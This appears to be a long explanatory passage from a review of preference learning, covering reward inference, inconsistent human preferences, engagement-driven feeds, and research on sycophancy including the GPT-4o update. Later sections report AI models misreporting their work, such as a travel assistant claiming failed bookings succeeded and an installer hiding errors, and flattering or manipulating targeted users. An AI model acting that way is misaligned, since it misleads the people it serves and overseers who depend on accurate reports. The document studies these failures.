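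The woman's words could provide more evidence. Suppose she would complain about her evenings to a friend with probability 0.6 if she feels pressured and 0.1 if she values responsiveness. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, one complaint makes pressure six times as likely as responsiveness. The assistant could also ask her a question whose answer would distinguish the two hypotheses. But 0.6 and 0.1 are assumptions about how her words reflect her values. People also complain to be polite, or to make a friend with a worse job feel better. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, what she says is part of her policy, so a planner that ignores the reward accounts for her complaints too.

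Observing her in other settings can separate the hypotheses without relying on what she says. Suppose the manager goes on leave and a relaxed deputy takes over. If the woman values responsiveness, the chance that she replies late at night stays at 0.73. If she only felt pressured, it falls to 0.27. Three evenings on which she waits until morning would then favour pressure by about 20 to 1. More evenings under the old manager would not separate the hypotheses, because both predict the same behaviour there.

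The same approach works for the ambiguity in rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's 2016 finding that observing optimal behaviour across a class of environments covering all the possible consequences determines the reward, except for its scale and a constant. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more settings can't help it separate values from mistakes. The manager's leave was informative only because the designer had specified in advance what pressure is and when it stops. If the late replies were a habit triggered by the manager's messages, they might also stop when the deputy takes over, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that the woman had been afraid.

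Normative assumptions specify which behaviour counts as an error, so they directly address the mixing of values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share such assumptions, because the theorems apply to human observers too, yet people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

One possible assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two rewards are opposites, but in both cases Alice acts rationally on her beliefs and makes the same move. If an observer could look inside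 her reasoning and see that she was estimating the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be much more likely. This assumes that the observer can correctly identify which part of her reasoning is the estimate, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

A normative assumption can also be wrong, which causes the kind of error that Skalse and Abate studied. Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption. Researchers have built more realistic ones, including models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk. Others have tried to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues, who tried this in 2019, learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

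A language model absorbs normative assumptions from people's writing, and these are a better response to Armstrong and Mindermann than a preference for simplicity. A model trained on writing about office life would give almost no weight to the possibility that the woman wants to lose her evenings and keeps failing to, or that sending an email brings her 102 units of relief. Their theorem shows that such judgments can't come from her behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out getting them from what other people have written.

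But a prior only sets the assistant's starting guess. Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate what raters value from how much attention they paid and what they choose by default. Any reward fits the comparisons if the defaults are chosen to match, much as any reward fits any policy with a suitable planner. Neither a Bayesian prior nor a larger reward model adds the missing information to the comparisons. The same limitation applies to the late replies. If a language model judges from what it has read that a woman who answers at eleven is probably afraid of her manager, the assistant may start at 2 to 1 in favour of pressure. That may be sensible for most people in her position, but if she loves the job, the assistant will never be able to correct its guess from her late replies.

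## Inconsistent and conflicting preferences

The examples so far have assumed that the woman has one fixed reward function, even when the assistant couldn't tell what it was. But people contradict themselves and each other. Suppose an assistant asks people to rate the habit of answering the manager at night on a scale of 0 to 100. Their scores can vary for several reasons.

One is random error, such as misreading the question or clicking the wrong number. If each of the woman's scores misses her real opinion by about 10 points in a random direction, the average of 100 scores will typically miss it by only about 1 point.

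Her own preferences may also conflict. At noon she gives the habit a score of 20 because she has resolved to keep her evenings free. At eleven at night, with a message from her manager on the screen, she gives it 80. The average is 50, which doesn't match her opinion at either time. Collecting more scores would make the average more precise but not more accurate, and if the assistant mostly asks at night, the average will move towards 80.

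Different people may want different things. If half of an assistant's users want a full explanation and half want one line, an answer of average length may suit nobody.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on comparisons will rank options by their average value if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. Random slips can meet these conditions, but impulses don't, because they favour some options over others, and neither do disagreements about a particular answer.

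### The impulsive self and the forward-looking self

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people who browse posts or videos online.

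In the model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to continue. The forward-looking self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account that the impulsive self will sometimes be in control.

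The model has four parameters. While the forward-looking self is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. The time an item takes would be worth $W$ if the person spent it on something else. After each item, the forward-looking self wants to continue with probability $q$. The last parameter, $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

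A session has two phases. The first lasts until the forward-looking self has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar v - W$. In the second phase, the person would like to leave but can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$. The expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are therefore

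$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, the person stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens when $q$ is 0.8, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the forward-looking self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
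| 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 (14 if the person visited) | 0 (−6.5 if the person visited) |

When moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.7, engagement increases by 22% while the user's benefit falls by almost 90%. A platform that measured only engagement would see steady growth until moreishness passed about 0.714, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

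Engagement can also rise because the content improves. If moreishness stays at 0.5 and $q$ rises to about 0.842, the person again views 7.33 items per session, but the benefit is now 2.17. The platform can't tell this improvement from the harmful change by looking at session lengths. In other cases, making content more tempting also makes it more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

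The platform in this model is meant to benefit its users, so the harm comes from a mistaken inference, not from greed. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones. This seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously so for someone whose long-term plans leave no room for enjoyment.

As in Christiano's argument from mistakes, more behavioural data wouldn't solve the problem. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner had bought only small bags of Doritos because he finishes whatever is in front of him. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, and he ends up eating more than he wants to.

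The same problem affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but the data typically don't record how long a radiologist had been working, which makes these errors hard to correct.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference among 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, recruited in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

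Twitter users in the study rated tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and reading them made people feel worse about their opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

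Following people's stated preferences also had a drawback. Milli and colleagues simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

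By contrast, an earlier study of Facebook described by Kleinberg et al. found that the feed ranked posts from friends of other races or religions lower, even though people said they valued those posts just as much. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but favour their own political side deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect would correct the first bias but not the second.

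The Twitter study is limited because its simulated feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. An assistant also differs from a feed because people usually come to it with a request. But a developer that rewarded an assistant for long conversations would have the same difficulty telling satisfaction from temptation.

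### When a small majority outvotes a large loss

Comparisons from many people raise the further problem of *hidden context*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and the day of the week.

In one example, a company trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families in the United States. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some students may not find out how they could afford college.

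A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 users compare a new answer with the current one. The new answer would benefit 51 of them by 1 and harm the other 49 by 10. If everyone chooses what is better for them, the new answer wins by 51 votes to 49, but its average effect is

$$\frac{51 \times 1 - 49 \times 10}{100} = -4.39$$

More voters in the same proportions would only make the reward model more certain that the new answer is better.

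Random error would help here, because people's mistakes can reveal how much they care. If the users were noisily rational with $\beta = 1$, those who gain 1 would choose the new answer 73% of the time, and those who lose 10 would almost never choose it. The new answer would get about 37% of the votes and lose. It wins only if $\beta$ is above about 3.9, when people choose so reliably that a small gain produces almost as many votes as a large one.

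With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks them by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. They also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Giving more weight to people with strong preferences is risky, because it could let a small group with extreme views control the result. Under a Borda count, raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

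A reward model can at least detect some of these conflicts. *Distributional preference learning* trains it to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that something hidden affected the judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

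| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both and using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range, which penalises answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. This roughly halved the failures with little loss of helpfulness. But the rule is cautious and doesn't measure average benefit, so it could also reject an answer that most people need and a few dislike. The Pell Grant information might still score well, since it only slightly inconveniences the wealthier students.

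Part of the problem lies in how developers combine the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the usual reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes one noisily rational comparison and satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, every method has a distortion of at least

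$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 5$, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get no more than about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. *Nash learning from human feedback* comes close to this limit for large $\beta$. It looks for a mixture of answers whose lowest vote share against any other mixture is as high as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation can do much worse. When training must also keep the assistant close to its starting model, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and in some cases it has no upper limit. These worst-case results don't estimate how real assistants perform, but they show that a better voting rule could recover some of the satisfaction lost with the usual methods.

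### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters depends on what they are judging. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data, people comparing 300 pairs of answers agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. But they picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases, so most of their disagreements involved one person calling a tie.

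In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that nine people's scores for 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967. Disagreement is therefore not inevitable, and the level of agreement on one task is a poor guide to the level on another.

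People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT in their own lives, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted. When ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

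This inconsistency limits how well any system could predict people's choices. If all the comparisons were equally uncertain and there were no ties, 68% agreement would mean that people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, so even a perfect model of each person would be wrong about one choice in five. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

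In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of AI answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers found pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to the same request in different words.

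These differences looked systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, because someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful will rarely contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. But if inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people won't cancel out the effect of their inconsistency.

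### Preferences that form when someone asks

The person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably had no opinion about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

In other cases people do have relevant opinions, but they combine them into a preference only when asked. One PRISM participant rated an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as *constructed preferences*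 like this one.

The form of a question can also change the preferences people express. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose option A over option B but rate B higher. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose a woman picks a friendly email draft over a formal one when she sees them side by side, but scores the formal one higher when she rates each separately. If she does this every time, her choices and her ratings are each consistent, so repeating the tests won't show which reflects her real preference. An assistant trained on her comparisons would write friendly emails, while one trained on her ratings would write formal ones. Developers who combine both kinds of feedback treat them as evidence of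 the same preference. Ghafouri and colleagues don't measure how often the two conflict in this way for AI answers.

A user asked to choose between two drafts may have had no preference until the assistant asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that using an assistant can change what people want. If preferences form or change in this way, the goal of a system that tries to satisfy them is unclear.

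### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They suggest modelling a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options by each value that matters, weighs those evaluations for the occasion, and then chooses. The weighing can differ in another context, so the resulting preference may not apply there. When a person's preferences change over the years, the preferences themselves don't determine whether an assistant should serve the old or the new ones.

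"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than aim to match human preferences. For a narrow system, these are the criteria for doing its task well. For a general assistant, they are the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what the person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and leaves the choice open. It puts the person's values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and may refuse to help harm them.

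Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. A contractor who picks the more helpful of two answers to somebody else's question is judging which one better meets a standard of helpfulness, not reporting what she wants for herself. On this view, comparisons are evidence about the standard, and the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help them.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. It argues that even coherent and widely shared preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction, so AI should follow what people hope for on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery.

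But people would have to choose and apply these standards, and their judgments about standards can be as inconsistent as their other judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues note that different raters may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater can apply her own meaning consistently, so asking her again wouldn't expose the misunderstanding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't offer a definitive list of standards, and think society will have to negotiate them.

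### The defence of preferences

The best-known theoretical argument for using preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved a theorem that alignment researchers have since applied to AI. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that the AI's do too, and that everyone holds the same beliefs about what will happen. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

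$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Anyone who rejects this formula has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the axioms, because people can't always rank their options. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be would choose equal weights.

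With equal weights, the formula rejects the answer that benefits 51 people by 1 and harms 49 by 10. So that example is an objection to measuring preferences with votes that leave out how much people care, not to satisfying preferences. The two-selves model also supports this defence. Kleinberg and colleagues criticise platforms for inferring preferences from behaviour, but they still judge the outcome by what the forward-looking self prefers.

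Inconsistent choices can also be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating non-attitudes and reactions to wording the same way. They also expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better, which fits the higher agreement for "much better" in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually decide how much money quality is worth or how much time comfort is worth.

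Aiming to satisfy a user's considered preferences also gives her authority over the assistant. Suppose the woman thinks about her evenings during a long holiday, with no messages from her manager, and decides that she does want to answer messages at night. If the assistant aims to satisfy her considered preferences, her decision is final. If it aims to be a good assistant, the outcome depends on how much weight the people who wrote the standard gave to her autonomy, and she may have had no say in it.

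## When the assistant shapes the feedback it learns from

The woman's decision on holiday to keep answering at night looked like her own because her manager wasn't there to influence it. But suppose she had discussed it every day with an assistant that kept praising her dedication. The praise might have lifted her mood, then convinced her that good employees answer at night, and finally changed what she wanted. If she gave the assistant a thumbs-up at any stage, her rating could help train the next version to praise people more.

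Answers and feedback form a loop: an answer affects the user, the user gives feedback, and training uses that feedback to change later answers. Even if nobody intends it, training reinforces whatever precedes a good reaction, whether the answer helped the user or only made her easier to please. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests.

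### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

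An invented example shows how a modest change in weighting could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer loses by 0.1 points. If they count for 40%, it wins by 0.2, and reinforcement learning starts to favor flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

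The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users. That was weak reassurance, because the test relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

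By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a later update, focused on users in distress, reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%.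 These gains came from OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour, because users' ratings had favoured worse answers.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model makes an assistant agree more with users' false beliefs. Suppose the woman writes that her contract obliges her to answer at night, which it doesn't. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees with her with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects her. Training with penalty $\lambda$ weights each answer by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, as with the two email drafts, so the probability of agreement changes by

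$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the model is almost certain of the facts whatever the user believes, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training makes little difference.

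When the penalty is strong, the comparison depends on the average reward for each kind of answer. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers matter more. The table shows two invented cases in which the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time. In the first, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. In the second, corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3.

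| Penalty $\lambda$ | Agreement after training, first case | Agreement after training, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 58% |

In the second case, with the same reward model, light training makes the assistant more honest, but heavier training makes it much less honest. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would get the wrong impression.

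The bias in the reward model comes from its raters. Shapira and colleagues proved that, if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when their average log-odds of beating corrections are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower. If it wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, its average log-odds are slightly negative. The bias need not favour one side of a debate, because raters who prefer answers that support the user can reward agreement with opposite opinions on the same topic.

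To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more candidates produced more sycophancy. On the remaining questions, which were the majority, it reduced sycophancy and made the assistant more truthful.

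They also derived the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts $\lambda \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, whenever that quantity is positive. In the first case in the table, this penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 20%, so the model is still as sycophantic as it was before this stage of training. The correction also requires a detector that recognises both the false belief and the agreement. Users often only hint at what they believe, and the assistant could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar agreement score reduced sycophancy.

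### Where the bias comes from

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three public sets of human comparisons and found that a liking for flattery doesn't fully explain raters' choices. They used a language model to judge how far each answer supported the user's claims and whether those claims deserved support. A preference for agreement can be reasonable, because agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic.

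In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of raters and instructions can therefore determine whether the reward model learns to favour agreeable answers or disfavour them.

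Replacing the raters with an AI model doesn't reliably remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose 20 attractive values that were likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write grading criteria for each. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to score well on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

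The largest effect came from personalisation, which needed no training. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of a fictional user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect. Long conversations about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, while long conversations containing personal details increased it, even when the details belonged to another person. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But they suggest that a note about a user can also change how readily the assistant contradicts her.

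### Pleasing some users or lowering the bar for all

Only some users reward flattery. An assistant that learns from everyone's reactions could flatter those users and stay honest with the rest, or it could become more flattering to everyone. Two experiments produced opposite results, depending on what the model could tell about each user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some of these simulated patients were described as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they approved of being encouraged. Even when only 2% of the patients were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage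 their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could get the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, because the tests contained few cues like those that triggered the behaviour. Two remedies worked only partly. Adding conversations from safety datasets barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. In another setting, where the model helped users book travel, it learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the travel assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

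In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to hold supportive conversations with simulated people, using their emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these people wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers hid this preference from the model and varied the share of people who had it from zero to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

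Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training with no validation-seekers in the population hardly changed this share, but each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also told innocent posters more often that they were in the right. It could still distinguish the two groups as well as before, but it had lowered its standard for taking the poster's side.

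Asking for honesty did not measurably protect users. When at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong, the trained models' endorsement still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 without the request. So the people who wanted validation during training changed the answers for people who explicitly asked for honesty. This fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof about hidden context, since a learner that can't tell users apart has to average over them.

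When Zhang and colleagues told the model each simulated person's goal during training, it behaved much more like the one Williams and colleagues had trained. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Both experiments used small models and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues designed their users to reward harmful answers. Together, the results suggest that if a deployed assistant keeps no notes about its users, a few users' wish for flattery may affect how it treats everyone. But if it has a note that someone "needs reassurance", training could teach it to use such notes to decide whom to flatter.

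### Feedback from people who can't see the problem

Some users object to flattery, which could break the loop. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users described submitting deliberately bad business ideas to see whether the assistant would object, or comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing such behaviour in every context.

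People who post about sycophancy have noticed it, but other users may not. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student debugged two programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students kept more of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse. Yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Training an assistant on those ratings would not have favored correcting misconceptions over endorsing them.

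Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed a more general version of the problem, in which raters see only part of what happened. A rater judges the result she infers from what she saw, so training favours behaviour that looks good to her. This can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the assistant makes raters overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, so it looks better to them. In *overjustification*, it makes raters underestimate its work by less than the best policy would, but does worse work.

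Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are invented. A working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. The installation works half the time. When the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she values the result at −0.6.

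| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to hide errors. In this example, the training rewards hiding them unless she thinks that more than five in six silent logs come from hidden failures.

Overjustification is less obviously bad, because it gives the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail. The adviser understands the work better, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next. An assistant might similarly fill its reports with unnecessary proof of its effort.

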